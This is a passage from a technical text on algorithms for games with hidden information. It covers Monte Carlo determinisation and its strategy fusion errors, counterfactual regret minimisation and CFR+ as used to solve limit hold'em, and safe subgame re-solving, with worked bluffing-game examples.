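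Single scores looked much better against actual opponents. Brown and colleagues played full no-limit hold'em against Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot, two programs that had won the annual computer poker competition. They measured results per hand in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand).

| Method | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Precomputed strategy, no search | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
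| Search with one score per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several scores per position | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Searching with a single score for each position eliminated most of the precomputed strategy's losses to Baby Tartanian8. Neither opponent searched during play or adapted to the strategy it faced, so the matches did not test for the weakness that an exact best response would find.

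### Guessing the hidden cards

A program can also get rid of the hidden information. It deals the unseen cards at random in a way that fits everything it has seen, then solves that deal as if all the cards were face up. After repeating this for many deals, it plays the move with the best average result. Researchers call each guessed deal a determinisation and the method perfect information Monte Carlo search.

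In the bluffing game, player 2 always holds the queen, so player 1 has nothing to guess. When player 1 holds a jack, the method solves the game as if both cards were face up, and player 1 checks. The method never bluffs, however long it runs, because a bluff only works against someone who can't see the card.

After a bet, player 2 has to guess whether player 1 holds the jack or the king. If the program gives the two cards equal weight, as the deal does, it responds as if player 1 bet every hand, so it always calls. An opponent can exploit never bluffing for 1/3 of a chip and always calling for 1/6.

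If two such programs play each other, player 1 wins an average of 1/2 a chip per hand, which is more than the value of the game. It wins only because its opponent never folds, so the match makes player 1's strategy look stronger than it is.

Player 2 could improve the guesses by taking player 1's habits into account. But if player 1 never bluffs, player 2 would then always guess a king and always fold, which is even more exploitable than always calling.

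### Strategy fusion and non-locality

The bluffing game is small enough that we can see the mistake directly. *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (Frank and Basin, 1998) studies the method in bridge and identifies two kinds of error, strategy fusion and non-locality, that remain however many deals the program guesses. *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search* (Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2010) illustrates both with very small game trees.

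The tree for strategy fusion has two possible worlds, and neither player knows which is real. Player 1 can move right and win for certain, or move left and later have to choose between two options, a and b. Option a wins in world 1 and loses in world 2, while b does the opposite.

A program that guesses the world and solves it as a game with no hidden information finds that moving left wins in both worlds, by later choosing a in world 1 and b in world 2. It therefore rates left as a certain win, the same as right, and may pick either. But the method has fused two strategies, one for each world. A player who moves left won't know which to follow, and will lose half the time if the worlds are equally likely.

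Strategy fusion doesn't always lead to a bad move. If moving right lost for certain, the program would correctly move left, although it would still overestimate its chances. The error leads to a worse move only when the right answer to a later choice depends on the hidden information and a better alternative avoids that choice.

This explains a habit of GIB, a bridge program that Matthew Ginsberg introduced in 1998. An article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's notes that the approach tends to put off important decisions. GIB analyzes each guessed deal with every card's location given, so in that analysis postponing a decision does no harm and gathering information has no benefit. A human player might give up a trick to find out who holds a card, but GIB would do this only by accident.

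Non-locality concerns what a player can learn from the opponent's moves. This time player 1 knows which world is real and player 2 doesn't. In world 1, player 1 can win immediately. In world 2, the same move loses immediately, so player 1 passes the turn to player 2, who has two replies, one right in world 1 and the other right in world 2.

If player 2 gets to move, the real world must be world 2, because player 1 would have taken the win in world 1. Player 2 can therefore always find the right reply. But the guessing program searches only what can happen from this point on, so it gives both worlds equal weight and chooses at random. The information it needs is in a branch that player 1 turned down. The same problem arose in the bluffing game, where player 2's correct calling rate depends on the payoff for checking the jack.

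*Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank et al., 1998) tested how much these errors matter on a large set of bridge problems with known solutions. Guessing and averaging solved 66% of them. A method called payoff-reduction minimaxing solved over 95%, and its solutions revealed five mistakes in the expert text the problems came from.

### One search tree for all the guesses

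Monte Carlo tree search is the method behind most of the strong Go programs. It plays a large number of simulated games from the current position and records two numbers for each move: the average result v and the number of times n it has tried the move. At each position in the tree, it picks the move with the highest value of

v + C × √(ln(n_total) / n),

where n_total is the number of visits to the position. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that it has rarely tried. The constant C sets the balance between them. With perfect information, the search converges to the best move.

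We can adapt Monte Carlo tree search to hidden information by keeping one set of records per information set instead of one per position. Each simulation deals the hidden cards afresh, but the player to move consults the same records whatever the deal. The program can no longer plan to choose a in one world and b in the other, which removes the strategy fusion in the earlier example. Whitehouse (2014), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for games with Hidden Information and Uncertainty*, developed a family of these methods and found that they beat guessing and averaging. A commercial version of the card game Spades with over 2.5 million downloads uses one of them.

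Sharing records doesn't make the search converge to an equilibrium, though. The formula suits choices whose average payoff stays fixed. In the bluffing game, the average payoff for betting a jack depends on how often player 2 calls, which changes as player 2's own records change. Each player's past results come from an opponent who has since changed their play, and nothing pushes the two players towards bluffing one time in three and calling two times in three.

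Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2011), in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, tested this in Kuhn poker by comparing tree search over information sets with a sampling method that provably approaches an equilibrium through repeated play. Kuhn poker's equilibria are known exactly, so they could compare the current strategy with the correct one every 10,000 simulations. They measured the squared difference between the learned and equilibrium probabilities, and the total probability of playing actions that are never worth choosing, such as folding a king, but they didn't calculate exploitability.

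Both errors fell close to zero for the equilibrium method. Tree search settled slightly away from equilibrium, at a point that depended on C, even though Ponsen and colleagues had chosen the best of several values. It also still played some actions that are never worth choosing, though less often over time. The researchers conclude that tree search's strategy is exploitable but wouldn't lose much to an equilibrium player.

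They then tried both methods on heads-up limit hold'em, which they shrank by sorting hands into ten groups by strength and having the players forget earlier groups. Tree search quickly reached a reasonable strategy, but its results against a precomputed equilibrium strategy then stopped improving. The other method learned more slowly but kept improving and eventually overtook it. Each tree search simulation also takes less time and memory, so its early lead would have been larger if they had plotted results against computing time.

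Neither method did clearly better than the other against existing poker programs. Over 10,000 hands, tree search won 0.077 small bets per hand from Poki, a rule-based program, and lost 0.103 to Sparbot, which plays an approximate equilibrium. The equilibrium method won 0.059 and lost 0.091. The standard deviation of these results was about 0.06, so the differences between the two methods could easily be chance. Sorting the hands into 100 groups instead of ten made more difference, with the equilibrium method then winning 0.191 from Poki and 0.046 from Sparbot.

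### Why guessing works well in some card games

Guessing and averaging has done surprisingly well despite these errors. Long and colleagues note that computer bridge players were very weak before GIB, and that by 2001 GIB was the strongest computer player in the world and roughly as good as a human expert. According to Dr. Dobb's, GIB competed against 34 of the world's best card players at the 1998 world championship, in an invitational contest with 12 card-play problems. It led halfway through and finished 12th, taking about ten minutes per problem when the human players had 90. Similar programs have played Skat, a three-player German card game, at expert level and have done well at Hearts.

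Long and colleagues wanted to know what these games have in common. They generated small artificial games in which each player has eight possible hands, each game lasts eight moves, and every ending is a win or a loss. They varied three properties:

- Leaf correlation is the chance that the last move makes no difference, because both of the final options lead to the same result.
- Bias is how strongly the endings favour one player.
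- The disambiguation factor is how quickly the players find out what the hidden cards are.

For each combination, they generated 10,000 games and had a guessing program play each one twice against an equilibrium player, swapping seats. They did the same with a player who moved at random.

Guessing the hidden cards worked worst when leaf correlation was low. In these games the result is usually still undecided at the last move, so a program that can see all the cards finds a win at the end of almost every line. Its early moves therefore all look equally good, and it has little basis for choosing among them. Guessing worked much better when players learned the hidden cards quickly, because the method is correct once all the cards are known.

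They then measured the same properties in real games. In Skat and Hearts, leaf correlation was between 0.8 and nearly 1, and each play revealed a card, with a disambiguation factor of about 0.6. In artificial games with these properties, guessing lost only about 0.1 points a game to the equilibrium player, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and scored about 0.4 points more than random play. In Kuhn poker, leaf correlation is 0.5 and the players learn nothing about each other's cards until the end. In games with those properties, guessing does little better than random play.

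Researchers have also measured the loss directly in Skat. With three tricks left, about 15% of games are still undecided. In 3,000 such games, guessing lost an average of 0.42 tournament points per deal compared with a computed solution, or 0.063 points per deal over all games. That adds up to about 11 points over a typical tournament of 180 deals, which is barely noticeable because the standard deviation of a tournament score is 778 points. These figures cover only mistakes in the last three tricks, and because Skat has three players, the computed solution isn't guaranteed to be an equilibrium.

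### Playing strength and exploitability

Long and colleagues also tested guessing in Kuhn poker, where they could measure its worst case exactly. In equilibrium, player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip (about 0.056) per hand to player 2. The last column is the equilibrium value for each seat minus that player's result against a best response.

| Player | Seat | Against equilibrium | Against a best response | Exploitability |
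|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | player 1 | −0.161 | −0.417 | 0.361 |
| Random | player 2 | −0.130 | −0.500 | 0.556 |
| Guessing | player 1 | −0.056 | −0.083 | 0.028 |
| Guessing | player 2 | 0.056 | −0.166 | 0.222 |

Against an equilibrium player, the guessing program did exactly as well in both seats as an equilibrium player would have done. In Kuhn poker, avoiding the actions that are never worth choosing is enough to achieve this, and the program avoided them. But as player 2 it won 0.056 chips a hand against the equilibrium player and lost 0.166 a hand against an opponent that knew how it played. Playing more hands against the equilibrium player would not have revealed this weakness.

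The same thing happens in the bluffing game. If player 2 calls two bets in three, a player 1 who never bluffs wins 1/3 of a chip per hand, which is the most anyone can win against that opponent. Never bluffing hurts player 1 only when player 2 starts folding to every bet.

Beating strong opponents is weak evidence that a strategy is close to equilibrium. Being far from equilibrium may not matter much for a bridge program that plays each opponent for a few deals, but it matters more for one that plays the same people for thousands of hands, since they have time to work out its habits. Long and colleagues acknowledge that they tested guessing in their artificial games only against an equilibrium player, and that its losses could be substantially worse against someone trying to exploit it.

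### AlphaZero with hidden information

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and scores positions, and Monte Carlo tree search improves on the suggested moves. The network then trains on the results. *Student of Games* (2023) notes that AlphaZero mastered these three games without hidden information using one algorithm, but could not play poker.

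In *AlphaZe∗∗*, Blüml, Czech and Kersting (2023) changed as little of AlphaZero as possible to see how far they could get. Their program guesses the hidden information several times, runs AlphaZero's search on each guess, and averages the resulting move probabilities. The original method averages the scores instead, which gives more weight to guesses in which the player is doing well. They also let the program play with the hidden information revealed during the early part of training.

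They tested it mainly on Barrage Stratego, a board game in which each player has eight pieces whose ranks are hidden from the opponent, and on Dark Hex, in which players can't see each other's stones. In Barrage Stratego, it beat four existing programs and lost to a fifth, P2SRO, which is based on game theory. Its results were also much weaker than those of DeepNash, another program based on game theory.

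Blüml and colleagues chose games in which players gather information as they go. Attacking a piece in Stratego reveals its rank, and trying to place a stone on an occupied space in Dark Hex reveals that the opponent is there. Long and colleagues found that guessing works better in games with this property. Blüml and colleagues left out poker, saying they wanted to stay close to the kind of board game in which AlphaZero is strong.

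The main objection to their approach is that the value of a move may depend on how often the player makes it, as it does with a bluff. They respond by telling the network which pieces are still hidden, even in guesses where the search treats them as visible, so that it can learn to keep an important piece concealed. But the search still solves each guess as a game with no hidden information, and they accept that they can't prove that the method converges to an equilibrium. They also point out a new problem they call strategy hopping, in which the program may follow one plan on one turn and abandon it on the next because it makes fresh guesses at every move.

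*MAPLE* (Li, Guei and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It keeps a single search tree over information sets. When the search reaches a new point in the tree, a neural network scores that point under each of several guesses about the hidden information, and the method averages the scores. It drops any guess that makes one of the moves leading there illegal. This avoids re-evaluating every position on the path, which the usual tree search over information sets requires because each simulation uses a new guess. *MAPLE* also trains a second network to pick guesses that fit what the player has seen.

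This raised the win rate against the same opponents from 59% to 88% in Phantom Go, a version of Go in which players can't see each other's stones, and from 68% to 82% in Dark Hex. The improvement probably comes partly from the shared tree and partly from better guesses. But a win rate against fixed opponents doesn't limit how much a best response could win. Even the guessing program in Kuhn poker did as well as possible against its equilibrium opponent.

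Programs for these games have improved a great deal since Blüml and colleagues did their tests. *Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information* (2026) describes Ataraxos, which won all four 50-game series it played against three of the four top-ranked human players of Barrage Stratego. Each of the three had won the world championship twice.

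## Solving the whole game by repeated play

If both players in the bluffing game keep switching to a best response, play cycles forever. Repeated play can still find the equilibrium if each player adjusts gradually to all past rounds and we average each player's strategies over those rounds. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, applies this idea to a whole game tree. It became the main practical method for trees too large for a linear program.

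### Regret matching in the bluffing game

A player's regret for an action is how much more the player would have earned by choosing that action in every round so far, against what the opponent actually did. In regret matching, the player chooses among the actions with positive regret, each with probability proportional to its regret. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses among all actions with equal probability. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced the rule in 2000, building on a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956.

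Suppose both players start with a coin toss, so the bluffing rate b and the calling rate c are both 1/2. Player 1 earns an average of 3/8, but would earn c/2 = 1/4 by never bluffing and 1 − c = 1/2 by always bluffing. Player 1's regret is therefore 1/8 for bluffing and −1/8 for checking. Player 2 loses an average of 3/8, but would lose 1/4 by always calling and 1/2 by always folding, so player 2's regret is 1/8 for calling and −1/8 for folding. Each player has only one action with positive regret, so in the second round player 1 bluffs with every jack and player 2 calls every bet.

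In the second round player 1 earns 0, and would have earned 1/2 by checking the jack. The regret for checking rises to 3/8, while the regret for bluffing stays at 1/8 because player 1 bluffed every time in that round. Player 1 next bluffs at a rate of (1/8) / (1/8 + 3/8) = 1/4. Player 2 keeps calling, since calling was the right reply to constant bluffing. The table shows the results of applying the same rule for 100 rounds, and its last column gives the exploitability of the pair of average strategies.

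| Round | Bluffing rate | Calling rate | Average bluffing rate | Average calling rate | Exploitability of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.104 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.086 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.025 |

The current strategies never settle in these 100 rounds. In round 100 player 1 never bluffs and player 2 always folds, a pair with an exploitability of 1/2, twenty times that of the average strategies. The averages also fluctuate (the average bluffing rate is back up to 0.55 in round 17), but each new round has less weight, and they approach the equilibrium rates of 1/3 and 2/3.

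### Why the averages approach an equilibrium

The proof takes a few lines. Let A be the payoff table, and let p̄ and q̄ be the players' average strategies after T rounds. The best single row would have earned player 1 a total of T × maxᵢ (Aq̄)ᵢ. Player 1's total regret R₁ is this amount minus what player 1 actually won. The best single column would have held player 1 to T × minⱼ (p̄A)ⱼ, so player 2's total regret R₂ is what player 1 actually won minus this amount. When we add the two regrets, the actual winnings cancel:

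maxᵢ (Aq̄)ᵢ − minⱼ (p̄A)ⱼ = (R₁ + R₂)/T.

The first term is what a best response earns against q̄, and the second is what p̄ guarantees. The left side is therefore the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. In the bluffing game, the largest regrets after 100 rounds are 2.51 and 2.45. Dividing their sum, about 4.96, by 100 rounds and by two players gives the 0.025 in the table.

We still need to show that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. To do this, we bound the sum of the squares of a player's positive regrets. In each round, every action's regret changes by that action's payoff minus the payoff of the mixture the player used, so the changes average to zero under the mixture's probabilities. Those probabilities are proportional to the positive regrets, so the cross terms add up to zero when we expand the new squares, and the sum grows by at most the sum of the squared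 changes. If the player has n actions whose payoffs differ by at most L in any round, the sum is at most nL²T after T rounds, so no regret exceeds L√(nT).

This argument also proves the minimax theorem. The most player 1 can guarantee is u, and the least player 2 can hold player 1 to is v, so v − u is at most (R₁ + R₂)/T. This bound shrinks towards zero as T grows, while u and v are fixed, so v can't be larger than u. We already know that u can't be larger than v, so the two are equal. Unlike Loomis's proof, this one constructs the strategies, and it bounds the error after any number of rounds.

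The error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. In the bluffing game, n = 2 and L = 1, so the bound on exploitability is √2/√T. After 100 rounds the bound is 0.14, nearly six times the actual exploitability. Guaranteeing an exploitability of at most 0.01 takes 20,000 rounds.

### Keeping regret at each information set

Using regret matching directly on a long game would require a regret for every complete plan, and a player with thirty two-way decisions has about a billion plans. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues showed in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* that a regret for each action at each information set is enough.

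This requires a local measure of how good an action is, called its counterfactual value. To compute it at an information set, we take each position in the set and multiply the probability that the deal and the opponent's moves lead there by the player's average payoff from taking the action and then continuing with the current strategies. We then add up the results. We leave out the player's own probability of getting there, as if the player had deliberately played to reach the set. Otherwise, a set the player rarely reaches would get almost no weight, and the player would be slow to discover that better play there would make it worth reaching.

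In the first round of the bluffing game, a bet comes from the king with weight 1/2 and from the jack with weight 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If player 2 folds, she loses one chip against either card, for −1/2 − 1/4 = −3/4. If she calls, she loses two chips to the king and wins two from the jack, for −1 + 1/2 = −1/2. Tossing a coin between the two gives her the average, −5/8, so her regrets are the same as before, 1/8 for calling and −1/8 for folding.

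With only one decision per player, the local regrets are the player's whole regret. In a longer game, we have to show that small regrets at each information set add up to a small regret overall. To do this, we change a player's current strategy into any complete plan one layer at a time, starting with the player's first decisions. After each change, the player follows the plan through that layer and the old strategy afterwards. At each information set the plan can reach in that layer, the average payoff changes by the counterfactual value of the plan's action minus that of the old mixture. Over all layers, these changes add up to the full difference in average payoff between the plan and the strategy.

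Over T rounds, the regret for a plan equals the sum of the regrets for its actions at the information sets it can reach. The player's regret is therefore at most the sum of the largest regret at each information set, counting negative ones as zero. Regret matching at each set keeps each of these terms below a constant multiple of √T, so their sum grows no faster than √T.

A pass of the algorithm has four steps:

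1. Compute a strategy at every information set from the regrets, by regret matching.
2. Go down the tree to find how likely each player and the deal are to lead to each position.
3. Go back up from the endings to find the counterfactual values.
4. Add the new regrets to the stored ones, and add the new strategy to a running average.

To average the strategies, we average their realisation probabilities and convert the result back to a behaviour strategy, as we did with a mixed strategy. This weights each pass's strategy at an information set by the probability that the player's own choices under that strategy would lead there.

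Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's average regret per pass after T passes is at most Δ × |I| × √|A| / √T, where Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs, |I| is the number of information sets the player has, and |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them. Burch later proved that in limit hold'em the two players' total regrets after T passes are at most about 4,230√T and 8,292√T big blinds, more than 26,000 times lower than the best earlier bounds. The first of these bounds is useless until pass 7,767, because no player can regret more than 48 big blinds a hand, and that gives a lower limit before then.

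### Memory, time and the need for whole passes

In large games, memory is usually a tighter limit than computing time. CFR stores two numbers for each action at each information set, one for the regret and one for the average strategy, so its memory grows in proportion to the number of information sets. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) note in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* that the memory of efficient linear programming methods grows with the square of that number.

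Whether CFR or linear programming is faster depends on how accurate the answer has to be. For limit hold'em, Burch puts the worst case at about 5 × 10²⁵/ε² steps for CFR, where ε is the permitted error in big blinds, and at more than 10⁴⁶ steps for a standard linear programming algorithm. Both figures are very loose. Linear programming is faster when the answer must be very accurate, because each further digit of accuracy multiplies CFR's passes by 100 in theory but adds only a modest number of steps to the linear programming algorithm.

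A basic CFR pass visits the whole tree. A change in the opponent's strategy anywhere above an information set can change the odds on the hidden cards there, and a change anywhere below can change what each action is worth. To compute regret, the algorithm also needs values for the actions the player didn't choose. But if the opponent never reaches an information set, the counterfactual values there are zero, so a program can skip updating the regrets there for that pass.

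The other way to reduce the computation in each pass is to sample. Zinkevich and colleagues dealt one set of cards at random in each pass and updated only the information sets that those cards could lead to. They used a reduced version of limit hold'em that sorts hands into ten groups by strength in each betting round, which leaves about 1.65 × 10¹² positions. Each pass touched 18,496 of them, and a single processor core could do about 750 passes a second. After 200 million passes, the program had visited each position fewer than 2.5 times on average, but its strategy was exploitable by less than 13 thousandths of a small bet per hand. After two billion passes, which took just under 14 days, that fell to 2.2 thousandths. Both figures are for the reduced game, and an opponent who distinguishes between hands in the same group could win more.

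Dealing the cards at random is one case of Monte Carlo CFR, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues set out in general form in 2009. Monte Carlo CFR can also sample the players' moves. Each pass makes less progress because its regrets are noisy estimates, but for very large games there is no alternative to sampling. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* notes that the teams behind two strong no-limit poker programs had to compute the programs' initial strategies this way because the full tree was too large to traverse even a moderate number of times.

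### CFR+ and the solution of limit hold'em

Regret matching can be slow to switch to a better action. In the bluffing game, player 1 bluffs too often from round 46 to round 66, and player 2's regret for folding falls to −9.7. In round 67 player 1's bluffing rate drops below 1/3, which makes folding the better reply. But player 2 keeps calling every bet until round 88, while the regret for folding climbs back to zero.

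Oskari Tammelin's CFR+ fixes this by resetting every negative regret to zero after each update. If we applied the reset in round 67, player 2 would start folding some hands in round 68. CFR+ also gives pass t a weight of t in the average, so poor early strategies soon count for little. It updates the players in turn, so player 2 responds to the strategy player 1 has just computed.

CFR+ is much faster than CFR in most tests, although its proven error bound is no better. Burch offers a partial explanation. Ordinary regret compares a player with someone who always plays the same action. Burch proved that resetting negative regrets to zero, as CFR+ does, also keeps regret low compared with someone who switches actions a few times. Ordinary regret matching has no such guarantee, even for a single switch.

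Bowling, Burch, Michael Johanson and Tammelin used CFR+ to solve heads-up limit hold'em. Treating hands that differ only by a swap of suits as the same reduces the game to 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets. The regrets and the average strategy would still have filled 262 terabytes. The team rounded the numbers to integers and compressed them to less than 11 terabytes, which they spread over the disks of 200 computers. Each computer loaded its share of the subgames from disk one at a time, updated each one and wrote it back. Using disks instead of main memory added only about 5% to the running time. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues report in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* that the computation ran on 4,800 processors for 68 days.

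It took 1,579 passes, far fewer than the 7,767 at which Burch's bound for CFR starts to be useful. The team then computed an exact best response to the resulting strategy and found that its exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

Bowling and colleagues set the target at one thousandth of a big blind per hand by working out what a person could detect. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about five big blinds, so the average over that lifetime has a standard deviation of about 0.64 thousandths. Multiplying by 1.64, for 95% confidence, gives 1.05 thousandths. A perfect opponent who wins one thousandth of a big blind per hand on average would therefore have about a one in twenty chance of being behind at the end. For this reason they call the game "essentially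 weakly solved". "Weakly" means that the strategy does well from the start of the game. In chess-like games a stronger kind of solution gives the value of every position, but with hidden information a later position has no unique value.

The result also proved that the dealer has an advantage in this game, as poker players had long believed.

### First-order methods and convergence without averaging

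The main alternatives to CFR are first-order methods, which repeatedly move both players' strategies a step in the direction that improves their payoffs. They use the same sequence-form constraints as the linear program but don't solve it directly. Andrew Gilpin and colleagues adapted one of them, Yurii Nesterov's excessive gap technique, to game trees. Its error falls in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T, and a pass takes about as long as a CFR pass. But it stores three numbers per action where CFR stores two, and its step size needs tuning. Burch argues that CFR prevailed because it needs no tuning, uses only simple arithmetic, allows sampling, and often converges much faster than its bound.

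The gap between the two families has since narrowed. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, treat regret matching with resets as a first-order method that automatically sets its step size to the inverse of the regret vector's length. Predictive CFR+, a leading variant from 2021, uses the last round's payoffs to forecast the next round's. Its regret vector can get shorter, which makes its steps larger and its play less stable. As a result, its error in one three-by-three payoff table falls only as 1/√T. Zhang and colleagues adjust the forecast so that the vector never gets shorter. This guarantees an error proportional to 1/T without tuning, for payoff tables and for trees that have an equilibrium in which the players' own strategies can reach every information set.

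They compared four methods on six small games, including Kuhn poker, liar's dice and a version of Battleship, and no method was best on all six. The current strategies of their new methods also seemed to converge to equilibrium without averaging, and at a linear rate, meaning that each round multiplies the error by a roughly constant factor below 1. Such a method could work without the second table of numbers, and a program that has to act after a few seconds could use its latest strategy.

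Earlier methods achieved this by smoothing and restarting the updates, or by slightly altering the payoffs, and they needed tuning. Li and Huang (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching*, proved a linear rate for a version that needs no tuning and looks up the payoffs only once per round. At best, the error halves every two rounds. Their formula for the rate matched the rates measured on 240 random payoff tables. The proof requires every action outside the equilibrium to be strictly worse than those in it, and the step size to settle below a certain threshold. It covers only payoff tables, so the linear rate that Zhang and colleagues saw in game trees is still not fully explained.

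Li, Schultz and colleagues searched for better update rules by computer in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026). They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from CFR+, AlphaEvolve found a variant that had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 test games after 1,000 passes and ranked in the top three on the rest. Some of the games had three or more players, and in such games low regret doesn't guarantee an equilibrium.

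The researchers then removed parts of the program and found that three mattered: leaving the first 500 passes out of the average, discarding negative regrets almost immediately, and forecasting the next round's regrets. A simpler program with only these three parts did worse than the original on the four games used in the search but slightly better on the other fourteen.

The largest recent gains in speed come from doing the same passes faster. Graphics processors had been a poor fit for CFR, because a pass consists of millions of tiny steps that depend on one another. But the tree stays the same between passes and only the numbers attached to it change, so the program in Li and Huang's *GPU-CFR* (2026) lays the tree out once as flat lists, one level at a time, and replays the same recorded sequence of operations in every pass. It runs 30 to 80 times faster than the previous best program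 for graphics processors, and 14 to 258 times faster than a leading program for ordinary processors on the four largest test games. One pass over a late stage of a no-limit hold'em hand, with 83,040 information sets, takes about 0.4 milliseconds.

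## Solving part of a game safely

CFR has to pass over the whole game, or a simplified copy of it, before play begins. Nobody can pass over all of no-limit hold'em, so strong programs solve each subgame when play reaches it. This can go wrong, as we saw in the bluffing game. Player 2 can know that player 1 bluffs with one jack in three and still settle on folding every time, because within the subgame every reply to that bluffing rate is equally good.

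Researchers have found three remedies. A program can store how much the opponent could earn with each hidden hand. It can take its beliefs from a randomly chosen round of a solver's run. It can also solve a game with slightly altered payoffs, in which only one reply is best.

### Limits on what each hidden hand can earn

Burch and colleagues gave the first method with a guarantee, in the paper that redefined subgames. Suppose player 2 has an equilibrium strategy for the bluffing game but erases her calling rate to save memory. She keeps only player 1's average payoff from betting with each card against that strategy. With a calling rate of 2/3, a bet with the jack earns 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−2) = −1, and a bet with the king earns 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3. These are player 1's counterfactual values at the start of the subgame, before weighting by the 1/2 chance of each card.

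When player 1 bets, player 2 looks for a calling rate c that lets neither card earn more than its stored value:

- The jack earns 1 − 3c, which must be at most −1, so c is at least 2/3.
- The king earns 1 + c, which must be at most 5/3, so c is at most 2/3.

Only the equilibrium calling rate meets both limits. Always folding would exceed the jack's limit by giving player 1 a payoff of 1 with that card, and always calling would exceed the king's limit by giving player 1 a payoff of 2. The stored numbers also reflect the payoff for checking the jack, which the subgame leaves out. If that payoff were 0, the equilibrium calling rate would be 1/3, the stored numbers would be 0 and 4/3, and only a calling rate of 1/3 would meet both limits.

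Burch and colleagues proved in general that if none of the opponent's possible hands can earn more from the start of the subgame against the new strategy than against the original, the new strategy is no more exploitable in the whole game. To see why, we can compute the opponent's best response from the bottom of the tree upwards, giving each of the opponent's information sets the value of its best action. The new strategy differs from the original only inside the subgame, so it affects values in the trunk only through the values at the top of the subgame. If none of those rises, the value of the opponent's best response in the whole game can't rise either.

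To enforce the limits with an ordinary solver, Burch and colleagues add one move, called a gadget, at the start of the subgame. Chance deals the opponent a hidden hand with a probability that depends on the original deal and the re-solving player's earlier moves, but not on the opponent's earlier choices. The opponent then either takes the stored value for that hand, which ends the game, or enters the subgame.

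In the gadget game for the bluffing game, player 1 gets a jack or a king with equal chance and can take −1 with the jack or 5/3 with the king instead of entering. Player 1 gains by entering with the jack if player 2 calls less than 2/3 of the time, and by entering with the king if she calls more often. Player 2 therefore does best by calling 2/3 of the time, which makes the gadget game worth (−1 + 5/3)/2 = 1/3 to player 1. She keeps this calling rate and discards player 1's strategy from the solution, so she doesn't have to assume anything about how often player 1 bluffs.

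Burch and colleagues tested re-solving on Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards, two betting rounds and 936 information sets. They started from an almost exact equilibrium, discarded the strategy for the second betting round, and rebuilt it from the stored values. The exploitability of the rebuilt strategy kept falling in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of passes the solver made. With an earlier method that sets no limits, exploitability levelled off at about 0.08 chips a hand however long the solver ran. The limits added about a tenth of a percent to the running time.

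Stored values also let a program solve a game that doesn't fit in memory. In each pass, an algorithm called CFR-D solves the subgames one at a time against the current trunk strategy, sends their counterfactual values up to the trunk, and discards the solutions. It ends with a trunk strategy and the average values at the top of each subgame, which are enough to re-solve any subgame that play reaches. Limit hold'em would need less than 16 gigabytes this way, compared with over 200 terabytes for a complete strategy. But because each pass solves every subgame from scratch, the work needed to reach an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².

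### Improving on a flawed strategy

Poker programs usually start from a blueprint, a strategy that the designers compute in advance for a simplified version of the game, rather than from an equilibrium. Re-solving can improve the blueprint, but if the stored values come from a poor one, the limits are too generous.

The 2017 paper by Brown and Sandholm shows this with Coin Toss, in which player 1 either sells the coin, for $0.50 if it landed heads and −$0.50 if tails, or lets player 2 guess how it landed. The paper also lets player 2 forfeit, a bad option that pays player 1 $1. In the blueprint, player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits otherwise. Against this, letting player 2 act earns player 1 an average of $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. The table shows player 2's strategy after solving the guessing subgame in different ways. The last column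 gives player 1's average winnings from a best response, which are $0 in equilibrium.

| Method | Limit for heads | Limit for tails | How often player 2 guesses heads | Player 1's best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | – | – | 1/2, with some forfeits | $0.50 |
| No limits | – | – | always | $0.75 |
| Re-solving | $0 | $0.50 | 1/2 to 3/4, or the blueprint again | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| Maxmargin | $0 | $0.50 | 5/8 | $0.375 |
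| Reach-Maxmargin | $0.50 | $0.50 | 1/2 | $0.25 |
| Equilibrium values as limits | $0.50 | −$0.50 | 1/4 | $0 |

Solving without limits gives the worst result. In the blueprint, player 1 plays on with three quarters of the heads coins and half of the tails coins, so heads is the better guess, and the solver picks it every time. Re-solving can't do worse than the blueprint, but it may return the blueprint unchanged, including its forfeits. Maxmargin, which Matej Moravčík and colleagues introduced in 2016, maximizes the smallest amount by which any hidden hand's value falls below its limit.

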